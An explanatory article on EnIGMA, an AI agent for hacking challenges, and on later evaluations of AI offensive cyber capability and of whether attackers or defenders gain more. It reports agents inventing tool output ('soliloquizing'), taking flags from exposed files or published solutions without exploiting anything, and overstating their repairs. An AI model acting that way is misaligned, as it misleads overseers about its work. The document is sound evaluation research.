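# EnIGMA and the debate over AI agents that can hack

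## What is EnIGMA, and what did its authors say about misuse?

EnIGMA is an AI agent that solves hacking puzzles without human help. It pairs an existing language model with software that lets the model use security tools. Sixteen researchers, most of them at New York University and Princeton, published it in September 2024 and presented it in July 2025 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vancouver. The first author is Talor Abramovich of Tel Aviv University. People soon cited EnIGMA's results in debates about how fast AI systems are getting better at hacking, whether that ability favours attackers or defenders, and whether researchers should publish such agents for anyone to run.

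Those arguments arise because security work is dual-use, meaning that the skill used to find and repair a flaw can also be used to exploit it. An AI system changes how much skill a person needs or how much work one person can do. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can do with the system than without it. In *Forewarned is Forearmed*, a survey of AI agents in cyberattacks, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) separate capability uplift from throughput uplift. The first lets a novice break into a server, and the second lets an expert probe a thousand servers overnight instead of ten.

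### Agents, scaffolds and capture-the-flag challenges

A language model on its own only produces text. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent as a language model that repeatedly takes actions in an environment and receives feedback on them. The agent in *Cybench* (2024), a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, is a simple example. The model reads its memory and writes a response that contains a command. Ordinary software extracts the command, runs it on a computer and adds the output to the memory, and then the model takes its next turn. The memory holds only the original instructions and the last three responses with their results.

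The scaffold is everything around the model in this cycle: the instructions, the tools, the memory and the code that passes text back and forth. It can make a big difference to how well the model performs. In a test by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo fixed 11 percent of 300 software bugs with an ordinary Linux command line and 18 percent of the same bugs with a scaffold designed for language models.

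Researchers mostly measure hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, or CTFs, which come from hacking competitions. Each challenge hides a flag, a secret string that proves the solver succeeded (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026, *CTFusion*). The usual categories are cryptography, digital forensics, web security, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and binary exploitation (making a compiled program misbehave). The format suits automated testing because a flag is either right or wrong, so nobody has to judge the quality of the attempt.

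*D-CIPHER* (Udeshi, Shao and colleagues, 2025), which presents a later agent from a team that includes nine of EnIGMA's authors, describes an easy forensics challenge. The player receives a text file of seemingly random numbers and a note saying that the person who sent it insists it is a QR code. To solve the challenge, the player works out how the numbers could stand for black and white squares, writes a few lines of code to draw the picture, and runs a QR reader on it, which prints the flag.

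### What EnIGMA added to SWE-agent

Every step in the QR puzzle is a command that starts, prints something and ends. EnIGMA's main contribution concerns the many security tools that do not work this way.

The EnIGMA team started from SWE-agent, a scaffold by Yang and colleagues, according to an announcement from New York University's engineering school (NYU Tandon, 2025). Five of SWE-agent's seven authors later worked on EnIGMA. SWE-agent is designed to fix bugs in software projects, and it gives the model special commands for searching, viewing and editing files. The model can issue only one command per turn and must then wait for the result. Its instructions include a warning that the environment "does NOT support interactive session commands", with the Python prompt and the text editor vim as examples.

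A debugger is an example of the trouble such programs cause. It freezes another program mid-run so that the user can look at its memory. Once started, it prints a prompt and waits for input instead of exiting, so a scaffold that collects output only when a command ends has nothing to return. The model cannot send the debugger its next instruction, because its turn comes only after the scaffold returns a result. If the scaffold kills the debugger to break the deadlock, the frozen program is killed too, and the model has to start over.

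As a workaround, SWE-agent's instructions suggest writing a script in advance and running it in one go. That works when the solver already knows which steps to take, but in debugging, the solver often has to see the value at one address before knowing which address to look at next.

Udeshi and colleagues saw the resulting confusion in their own agent, which has no interactive tools. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, started the reverse-engineering program radare2 with no script or input, then tried to run radare2's internal commands. The restriction was still in use after EnIGMA was first published. In *SWE-rebench* (2025), a benchmark for software-engineering agents, the instructions given to models for test runs state that commands expecting user input "will result in an error".

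The EnIGMA team's solution was a set of interfaces it called interactive agent tools, which keep a debugger session open between turns. The model issues what looks like an ordinary command, the scaffold passes it to the waiting debugger, and the debugger's reply comes back as an ordinary result. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an extended version of the scaffold to train other models. They name debugging and exchanges with a remote server as the two uses for its interactive tools. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, credit EnIGMA with pioneering the approach.

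NYU Tandon explains the innovation somewhat differently in its announcement, stressing that debuggers and network analysers have buttons and visual displays. Language models process only text, so the team had to convert these visual elements into text. That is part of the difficulty, but SWE-agent also could not use vim or the Python prompt, which are already entirely text. An interface for a model therefore also has to handle programs that wait for input.

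EnIGMA also adds a second language model, which summarises long outputs before the main one reads them. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, and the output of a decompiler, a tool that turns machine code back into something closer to source code, can run to thousands of lines. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that some decompiler output was too long even for the summarising model, and replaced that model with a simpler summariser. The scaffold's instructions are specific to security work, and each attempt is limited to three dollars in model fees.

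### The test on 390 challenges

The team tested EnIGMA on 390 challenges from four benchmarks. They differ widely in difficulty, and so do the results.

| Benchmark | Challenges | Origin | Share EnIGMA solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYU CTF Bench | 200 | CSAW, a university-level competition, 2017–2023 | 13.5% |
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | picoCTF, a high-school-level practice site | 72% |
| HackTheBox | 50 | Cryptography and reverse-engineering puzzles from a training platform | 26% |
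| Cybench | 40 | Four professional competitions, 2022–2024 | 20% |

The scores on NYU CTF Bench, HackTheBox and Cybench come from runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Co-author Meet Udeshi, a doctoral student at NYU Tandon, called it the best model at the time, with OpenAI's GPT-4o second. A solved challenge cost between 35 and 91 cents on average. EnIGMA was state of the art, but across all four benchmarks it solved only about 120 of 390 challenges, and 72 of those were the high-school ones.

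According to NYU Tandon, EnIGMA solved more than three times as many challenges as previous AI agents. It is unclear how much of that lead came from its new tools, because the earlier agents may also have used older models. Udeshi and colleagues reran the older scaffold that New York University had built for its own benchmark, which lacks EnIGMA's interactive tools, with a more recent version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It solved 13 percent of NYU CTF Bench, almost the same as EnIGMA. It solved fewer challenges than EnIGMA on Cybench (15 percent to 20) but many more on HackTheBox (38 percent to 26). They attributed the older scaffold's improvement to better models. A newer model was therefore enough to remove most of the threefold lead EnIGMA had in mid-2024.

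Interactive tools clearly let a model do things it could not do before, but the scores by category also leave it less certain that the lack of such tools was what held agents back. On NYU CTF Bench, EnIGMA with Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in forensics, at 20 percent, and next best in binary exploitation, at 18 percent, where one would expect a live debugger to help most. It solved none of the web challenges. Without any interactive tools, D-CIPHER scored lower than EnIGMA in binary exploitation in its standard form, at 12.8 percent, but higher in one variant, at 28.2 percent.

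### Soliloquizing

While studying the agent, the team found a failure it named "soliloquizing". The exchange between a model and its scaffold is one long text in which commands alternate with results. The model should write a command and stop, but sometimes it also writes a plausible result for a program that never ran. It can then reason from the invented output and choose its next step without having run anything on the computer.

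NYU Tandon describes the phenomenon as previously unknown and says that it could have important consequences for AI safety and reliability. It differs from a chatbot getting a fact wrong because an agent is supposed to be reliable by checking its ideas against a real machine, and here it makes up the check. Telling the model to wait does not seem to be enough. SWE-agent's instructions already require it to write a single command and wait for the shell's response, and EnIGMA's format also expects one command per response.

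Soliloquizing does limited damage in a CTF. A flag is a long, unusual string, so a model that invents its results will almost always submit a wrong one, unless it has memorised the right one from its training data. Ordinary security work has no such check. An agent that soliloquizes while examining a company's server could report a hole that does not exist, or say it found nothing in a test it never ran.

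### The team's position on misuse

In NYU Tandon's announcement, Udeshi made the team's most specific public comments on what EnIGMA means outside competitions. He described CTFs as a gamified form of cybersecurity and said they are not the problems people face in the real world but are "very good simulations". He also argued that an agent that can solve CTFs has "substantial cybersecurity skills" which people can put to other uses. One possible use, according to the announcement, is assessing real systems for vulnerabilities, where an agent could "try hundreds of different approaches" on its own.

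These remarks fit together, but the second is weaker. A CTF always contains a flaw that somebody can find in reasonable time, whereas a real network may have no such flaw, and its defenders may notice the attempt. Most of the skill EnIGMA demonstrated was also at high-school level. The point about hundreds of approaches holds up better because it doesn't depend on the agent being especially good. An agent that succeeds once in ten tries, at less than a dollar a try, is useful to somebody who can wait, which is what Xu and colleagues call throughput uplift.

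According to the announcement, the researchers acknowledge that EnIGMA could help security professionals find and patch vulnerabilities more efficiently, but that others could misuse it. The announcement doesn't estimate how likely or serious that misuse would be. The 390-challenge test could not have provided such an estimate because it measured what the agent does alone. Measuring how much the agent helps people would require comparing their performance on the same tasks with and without it.

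The team notified representatives of major AI companies, including Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, about its results, which is the only precaution the announcement mentions. All three companies build models that such an agent can use, and the two best models in the team's tests came from Anthropic and OpenAI. The announcement does not say when the team contacted the companies or how they responded. The agent is open source, and Lee and colleagues were still using it as a test agent in work published in 2026.

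None of these statements comes from Abramovich personally. The acknowledgement of dual use is the team's, as its university reported it, and the argument that CTF skills carry over is Udeshi's. Abramovich is a master's student in computer science at Tel Aviv University and a senior software engineer at the chip maker NVIDIA, and earlier worked as a cybersecurity researcher in Israeli intelligence. Abramovich presented the EnIGMA poster at ICML with Minghao Shao, a doctoral student at NYU Tandon. On a personal website, Abramovich gives finding security vulnerabilities as an example of a complex task that language models might do autonomously, but writes nothing there about misuse or whether such agents should be public. Web searches for Abramovich's name found no separate statement on either subject.

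## How were its results used to judge how fast AI hacking is advancing?

In December 2024, three months after EnIGMA appeared, Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a much higher score on InterCode-CTF with a simpler agent. They compared their result with three earlier ones and concluded that language models were better at hacking than previous studies had found.

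| Agent | Published | Challenges solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's authors, with GPT-4 | 2023 | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Google DeepMind, with Gemini 1.0 | March 2024 | 24 of 81 | 29% |
| EnIGMA | September 2024 | 72 of 100 | 72% |
| Palisade Research | December 2024 | 81 of 85 | 95% |

AI hacking scores more than tripled between March and December 2024, but they depend partly on which model each team used and how it ran the test. Gemini 1.0, for example, scored lower in 2024 than GPT-4 had in 2023. Turtayev and colleagues attribute most of the rise to elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance, and think earlier teams had not tried hard enough.

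Poor elicitation matters because AI companies use such tests to decide when a model needs extra safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes two common triggers: a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that can carry out a whole attack without human help. A company that puts too little effort into testing a model may wrongly conclude that the model meets neither.

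### Is 95 percent comparable with 72 percent?

Palisade's agent had no interactive tools. GPT-4o wrote brief reasoning about the results so far before each command, and OpenAI's o1-preview wrote a plan partway through. The agent had up to 30 turns, a machine with common security tools preinstalled, and up to five fresh attempts at each challenge.

Two differences complicate the comparison with EnIGMA. First, Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 of the 100 challenges. Twelve needed internet resources that were no longer available, two required the agent to interpret images, and one had a flag that no longer matched its website. EnIGMA's 72 percent covers all 100. If EnIGMA solved all 15 excluded challenges, it solved 57 of the other 85, or 67 percent. If it solved none of them, it solved 72 of the 85, or 85 percent. Palisade's lead on the 85 shared challenges is therefore between 11 and 28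 percentage points.

The second difference is the number of attempts. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, list EnIGMA as a study without repeated attempts. In Palisade's early tests with a basic scaffold, going from one attempt to ten raised GPT-4 from 40 to 53 of the 85 challenges and GPT-4o from 26 to 43. Those gains of 15 to 20 percentage points are large enough to account for much of the lead over EnIGMA, and possibly all of it. Turtayev and colleagues later tested changes to seven features of their final agent, one at a time, but did not vary the number of attempts. Their results don't show that the simpler scaffold would beat EnIGMA's on equal terms.

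The claim about elicitation has better support. GPT-4o solved 43 challenges in ten attempts with the basic scaffold, and 79 in five attempts with Palisade's scaffold when it also wrote the plans. Because the model and challenges were the same and there were fewer attempts, the 36 extra solutions came from the way Palisade set up and instructed the model.

Turtayev and colleagues also checked whether the models had seen the answers in training. They became suspicious when an agent running on GPT-3.5 Turbo got stuck on some challenges and submitted flags from other challenges. They then asked the agent to submit flags without solving anything, and it got nine right. Seven of these took only one or two turns. They took this as a sign that the challenges were easy, but a memorised flag would also come out quickly. They concluded that the training data probably included part of the benchmark but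 that the improvement was real. Discounting all nine would still leave at least 72 of the 85 challenges solved. The check cannot rule out other help from the training data, such as a model remembering the method for a challenge but not its flag.

### Repeated attempts and cheap improvements

Researchers usually report repeated attempts as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. To estimate it, they run a task n times, count the successes c, and work out how often a random choice of k runs would contain at least one success:

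pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, and the fraction is the share of those choices in which every run failed. The benchmark score is the average of pass@k over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in 3 of 12 runs on a task has a pass@1 of 25 percent and a pass@5 of 84 percent, so its score depends heavily on k.

Whether a high k is realistic depends on the target. Wei and colleagues distinguish environments that an attacker can reset from those where earlier attempts affect later ones. An attacker can copy a program onto their own computer and attack it as often as they like, whereas a login page may lock the account after a few failures. Repeated attempts also suit hacking because success is usually obvious. An attacker who gets into a database knows the attempt worked and can ignore the failed ones.

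Wei and colleagues compare how earlier studies handled this in a table that covers EnIGMA, Cybench and several system cards, the documents in which companies describe their tests of a new model. Cybench allowed three attempts, OpenAI 12 for its o3 and o4-mini models, and Anthropic 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The British and American governments' joint test of OpenAI's o1 allowed ten attempts and varied the number of turns, up to 100. None of these studies let the agent improve itself between attempts.

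Wei and colleagues tested what such improvement could add. They used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain), with the older scaffold from New York University. On 36 InterCode-CTF challenges, it solved 58 percent in a single attempt. They then gave an imagined attacker eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36, and five ways to spend them:

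- making more attempts
- allowing more turns in each attempt
- having the model rewrite its instructions after each failure
- retraining the model on its own successful runs
- having the model redesign its scaffold

With this budget, performance rose from a baseline of 58 percent to over 80 percent, a relative gain of more than 40 percent. Rewriting the instructions worked best, but retraining the model on only 33 successful runs also helped.

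Part of the gain comes from Wei and colleagues' scoring, which allows one attempt for the baseline and several for the improved score. That is fair for an attacker who can start again, but gains were smaller where the attacker has only one chance. The test was also small, with each challenge worth almost three percentage points. Still, the experiment shows that a test score from the day of a model's release can underestimate what people will get the same model to do a few weeks later. This makes progress harder to measure, because some of the apparent improvement between two models may have been possible with the older one.

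### Cybench and official tests

Turtayev and colleagues considered InterCode-CTF too easy to measure further progress and called for harder benchmarks. Several official tests used Cybench, a harder benchmark with professional-level challenges. These included Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the US AI Safety Institute's joint test of o1.

EnIGMA itself has played a much smaller role. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, does not mention it in its accounts of its April and May 2026 tests, and there is no clear evidence that any official assessment has relied directly on EnIGMA's scores. The link is indirect, through academic papers, such as one by Wei and colleagues, that compare EnIGMA with the official tests.

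Cybench scores now vary greatly with the testing conditions. In August 2026, Milner, Shao and colleagues, in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, ran six of the strongest available models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with a limit of three dollars per attempt. The median model found the flag in 36 percent of its Cybench runs. EnIGMA had solved 20 percent in 2024 with the same spending limit. This comparison may understate progress, because newer models can make use of much longer attempts than the models of 2024 could.

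Official testers have added other measures, including ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. The British and American institutes used it in July 2026 to assess the Chinese model Kimi K3, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). ExploitBench may not stay useful for long, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has already achieved a perfect score, as SecurityWeek reported.

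### From puzzles to whole networks

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, AISI explains why it looked beyond CTFs. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level CTF tasks. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time. But even an expert-level CTF tests one skill in isolation, while a real attack can involve dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into.

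Its range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first exploring the network to taking it over. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models on it with a budget of 10 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. GPT-4o, the second-best model in the EnIGMA team's tests, completed 1.7 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens, which takes more computing power but no special skill from an attacker, improved results by up to 59 percent.

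Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10 and also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before.

AISI had planted weaknesses for models to find in its early ranges, but not in Zero Energy, a harder range that took five months to build. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The model's median run took 15.4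 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

These results are much closer to a real attack than anything EnIGMA did, but the conditions still favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public versions. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out.

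The absence of defenders may matter a great deal. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside evaluator Irregular reports that the model averaged 100 percent success on individual tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. But it scored only 52 percent on evasion tasks, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 percent. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

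That last finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own rating. OpenAI calls a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, without human help, the model can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. AISI considers its Zero Energy results consistent with a Critical rating for both Astra models. The disagreement may be about how well protected a target has to be, since Zero Energy has strong security controls but nobody responding to the attack.

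### Estimates of the speed

A range shows whether a model can complete one particular attack. To estimate the speed of progress, AISI uses time horizons, which measure a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It labels each task in a set of self-contained hacking problems with the time a human expert would need. It then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

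AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that the institute's estimate of the doubling time for time horizons fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. This raised the estimated growth rate from a little less than threefold per year to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

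Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, reached a similar result in a separate study with the help of ten security professionals. It estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

The exact figures are uncertain, especially for the most capable models. AISI timed human experts on little more than a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. These estimates can be inaccurate. AISI has put The Last Ones at both 14 and 20 hours of human work. Only six of AISI's tasks take eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, because without that limit the best models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. The general direction is more certain,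 since leaving out any single model only moves the pre-Mythos estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

People disagree about whether the latest models break with past trends. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* argues that recent gains follow long-term trends. Its example is a forecast from early 2025 that correctly predicted how much models would improve at fixing software bugs over the following year. That is evidence about programming more than about hacking, and AISI's hacking data show the newest models above the trend. AISI said in May that it could not yet tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. The NCSC was less cautious after the Zero Energy results. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) called them evidence of a step change.

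### How agents get their flags

All the CTF scores above are based on the assumption that an agent with the right flag got it by hacking. Milner and colleagues, eight of whose 11-member team had also worked on EnIGMA, tested this in an August 2026 study. They examined the step-by-step records of 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges from four benchmarks, including InterCode-CTF, Cybench and the EnIGMA team's HackTheBox set. For each correct flag, they looked for the first step that really exploited the target and checked whether it came before the flag appeared. Two language models labelled the attempts. Security researchers rechecked a sample of 92 and agreed with 93.5 percent of the verdicts that an exploit was genuine and 86.7 percent of those that found no demonstrated exploit.

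Only 72.9 percent of the 1,056 recovered flags came from a verified exploit, with the share ranging from 62 to 87 percent across benchmarks. For another 10.9 percent, the model correctly worked out the flag in its reasoning without running an attack, which arguably still shows skill. The remaining 16.2 percent had neither kind of support. Most of these flags were exposed where the agent could read them, and only 17 involved memory or outside sources. In one of those 17 cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it was meant to examine, described the challenge as "well-known" and produced the flag anyway. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target server and found the organisers' published solution on GitHub instead.

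Cybench had the largest share of unsupported flags, at 31 percent, so a hard benchmark is not necessarily reliable. Older challenges may also overstate agents' abilities in other ways. Milner and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues' finding that agents solved 14.4 percent of NYU CTF Bench but only 6.3 percent of challenges in live competitions, although the live challenges may also have been harder.

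When Milner and colleagues counted only verified exploits, every model's score fell by a similar proportion, between 17.4 and 22.6 percent. The drop varied more between benchmarks, averaging 11.4 percent on one and 29.8 percent on InterCode-CTF. A comparison of two models on the same benchmark is therefore more trustworthy than either score alone, although some models changed places in the rankings. All six models were recent, so it is unknown whether agents from 2024, including EnIGMA, took shortcuts as often.

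## Do such agents help attackers or defenders more?

Even a CTF score that counted only verified exploits would cover only attacks, because it measures how often an agent can break into systems built to be broken into. Whether attackers or defenders benefit more depends on how much better each side does with the agent than with its existing tools, and CTFs don't measure that improvement for either side.

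The score is also an uncertain guide to attack skill. Memorised or exposed flags can inflate it, but it can also be too low, as noted in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first edition of an evidence review that governments set up after the 2023 Bletchley Park AI summit. A benchmark counts a near miss as a failure, although a person with some experience could often correct the last mistake and finish the attack.

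### The case for an attacker's advantage

In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) argue that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term. They reviewed research papers and incident reports for each stage of attack and defence. Defenders already used AI to test their own systems and detect intrusions, but Guo and colleagues found no work on using it to install fixes, a slow process that is still mostly manual.

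Guo and colleagues list many dual-use skills, which they call equivalence classes. Reverse engineering helps a defender understand malware and an attacker understand a target. Software that installs patches automatically could also install malware. This overlap explains why defenders cannot keep the benefits to themselves, but it doesn't show that attackers gain more. Guo and colleagues base that claim on differences in what the two sides have to do.

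Attackers can tolerate far more errors than defenders, because an attacker needs only one working exploit while a defender has to guard against all of them. When an AI-generated attack fails, the attacker can usually change it and try again, or try it on thousands of other systems. When an AI detector misses an intrusion, the whole defence may fail, and its false alarms interrupt legitimate work. An agent as unreliable as EnIGMA can therefore still be useful for attack but would be poor at defence.

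Slow patching adds to attackers' advantage. A fix protects a system only after its owner has installed it, which involves testing it, resolving conflicts with other software and rolling it out to every machine. This takes hospitals 471 days on average, according to a figure that Guo and colleagues cite. Meanwhile, attackers can use the published patch to work out which flaw it fixes, then attack systems that don't have it yet. Some old systems never receive a fix. If AI speeds up the discovery of flaws but not the installation of fixes, the number of known, unpatched flaws will grow.

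Guo and colleagues also offer a more speculative reason. Because AI models are partly random, attackers and defenders who search the same program with similar tools may find different flaws. A defender could spend more on the search than the attacker, fix every flaw it found, and still miss the one the attacker found.

One exploit is not always enough for an attacker. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that completing an attack commonly takes several actions, each of which gives the defender a chance to notice. GPT-6 Astra's weak results on evasion tasks suggest that detection still matters. Guo and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for targets that nobody is monitoring, including many small organisations.

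They expect the advantage to pass if several things happen:

- defenders get access to the strongest models before attackers do
- AI systems write patches and other software verifies them automatically
- developers build software that is secure by design, ideally with mathematical proof that it has certain properties
- attackers face harsher penalties when they are caught

None of these measures is easy. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that early access means someone must decide who counts as an established defender. Proofs have so far required enormous effort. The one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took tens of person-years. Large organisations can already afford several layers of protection that small ones cannot.

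According to the first *International AI Safety Report*, AI would tip the balance towards attackers if it automated the tasks of attack but not the corresponding defences, or if adversaries could use the best AI while some defenders could not. Its examples of defenders at risk are small firms, hospitals with old and varied equipment, and electricity substations, whose operators are cautious about new technology.

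### Agents on both sides of a match

Guo and colleagues argue from incentives and costs. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested the question with attack-and-defence CTFs, in which each team protects its own machine while trying to break into its opponent's identical one. They ran 23 two-team matches of 15 minutes each on the training platform Hack The Box, which gave 46 team results. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, both using Claude Sonnet 4.

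| Outcome | Teams | Share of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking agent got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defending agent patched at least one vulnerability | 25 | 54.3% |
| Patched, and all services stayed available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Patched, services stayed available, and nobody got in | 7 | 15.2% |

Balassone and colleagues found that defending agents did nearly twice as well as attacking agents by the simplest measure, a statistically significant difference. That lead disappeared when defenders also had to keep their services running, as a real company would require. Defending agents often broke something by changing settings unrelated to the vulnerability, such as those for remote login.

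Balassone and colleagues argue that the result challenges claims that attackers have an advantage, since the defenders' rate did not differ significantly from the attackers' 28.3 percent on either of the stricter measures. But 46 results are too few to show that the sides were equal. On the strictest measure, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a lead of 3.6 percentage points for defenders to a lead of 29.7 points for attackers.

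The rules also favoured defence. Defending agents started with full control of their machine, while attacking agents knew only their target's network address. Fifteen minutes was often too short for an attack with several stages, and only one team gained complete control of its opponent's machine. A patch took effect as soon as the agent made it, so the matches left out the months of delay that much of Guo and colleagues' argument depends on. Balassone and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim the result holds for ordinary companies.

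The researchers also had a stake in the agent they tested, because two of them, including Balassone, work for Alias Robotics, the company that developed it. The stricter measures made the agent look worse, which is a point in the study's favour. But the paper ends by recommending the agent to defenders, which does not follow from the results.

### What people gain from AI

In a randomised trial commissioned by AISI, the research organisation RAND directly measured how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave 157 participants, some novices and others with technical backgrounds, challenges that formed three complete attacks. Half could use leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and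 half worked without AI.

The gains were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as AI helping them get started, through some mix of basic skills and motivation. Safeguards also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40 percent of those needed three or more follow-up messages.

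RAND's next study, published within a month, suggested that these findings were already dated. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in less than an hour, and the whole set cost under $20. The participants in the trial had eight hours and used models from August 2025 as chatbots.

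Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks. They did not repeat the trial with novices, but the inference is reasonable because their instructions to the agent contained no meaningful security knowledge, and humans helped only by dealing with programs that had stopped responding. Some of the reported times and costs may be a little low because one model used progress that a different model had left behind on a target.

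The two studies differ in the model and how people used it, and RAND did not separate the effects. Someone using a chatbot has to understand its advice well enough to act on it, whereas an agent runs the commands itself and corrects its own mistakes. A trial with chatbots can therefore greatly underestimate what the same people could do with an agent.

Neither study had anyone defending the targets. Sperisen and colleagues point out that AI may also be strengthening defenders, and that tests of attack alone don't measure this. They call for tests in which people or systems try to detect and stop the attack, although these cost more and the results depend on how skilled the defenders are.

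### Exploiting and repairing the same flaw

In October 2026, Heldt, Turk and colleagues compared attack and repair directly in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* They gave agents flaws in five pieces of software and asked them either to write a working exploit or to repair the flaw without breaking the program. No solutions to these flaws were public, so the agents could not look them up. Four were flaws the team had investigated, including some that it had reported privately and that were still unpatched. The fifth was a variant the team constructed.

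The researchers tested seven combinations of model and scaffold, allowing three hours per task. They wrote and reviewed automatic tests that scored each attempt from 0 to 1. Repair scored higher in two of the five cases, by 0.17 and 0.06. Attack scored higher in the other three, by 0.19, 0.33 and 0.52, and in two of those no repair earned any credit. The two scores use different criteria, so the gaps do not measure how much easier one task is than the other. The choice of software also reflects the team's expertise. In a separate set of cryptographic challenges, repair did better than attack.

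Heldt and colleagues also tested three agents on 209 publicly known flaws in how programs handle memory, scoring each attack or repair as a pass or a fail.

| Model and scaffold | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in OpenCode | 201 (96%) | 178 (85%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 167 (80%) | 120 (57%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode | 161 (77%) | 175 (84%) |

GPT-5.3-Codex seems to favour defenders because it was worse at attack than GPT-5.5, although its lead in repair is small and could be due to chance. GPT-5.5 managed 40 more attacks in the same scaffold but only three more repairs. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison shows that a more capable model can add much more to attack than to defence.

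A repair that stops one exploit may leave others open. Heldt and colleagues looked at 524 points in the defenders' work where the original exploit had stopped working, and at 92 of them another exploit still succeeded. They also ran 117 rounds in which a defending agent changed the code and an attacking agent, which could read the change, responded. The attacker won 115 rounds, but that figure exaggerates the attackers' skill because a patch that failed to build or broke the program also counted as a win for them. The team examined only five rounds in detail.

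Agents also overrated their own repairs. They reported a complete repair in 12 cases from the nonpublic software, but 9 of those repairs got less than full marks in testing. This hurts defenders more than attackers, who soon find out whether an exploit works. A defender who believes a false report may leave the vulnerability open until someone exploits it.

The study measured agents working alone, so it cannot show how well a security team would do with their help. A human reviewer might catch many of the bad patches. But review takes time, which Guo and colleagues expected to hold defenders back.

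### The International AI Safety Reports' judgements

The January 2025 edition of the governments' review described AI's effect on the balance between attackers and defenders as unclear, as did the October update. In the second full edition, published in February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) still considered it uncertain which side would benefit more.

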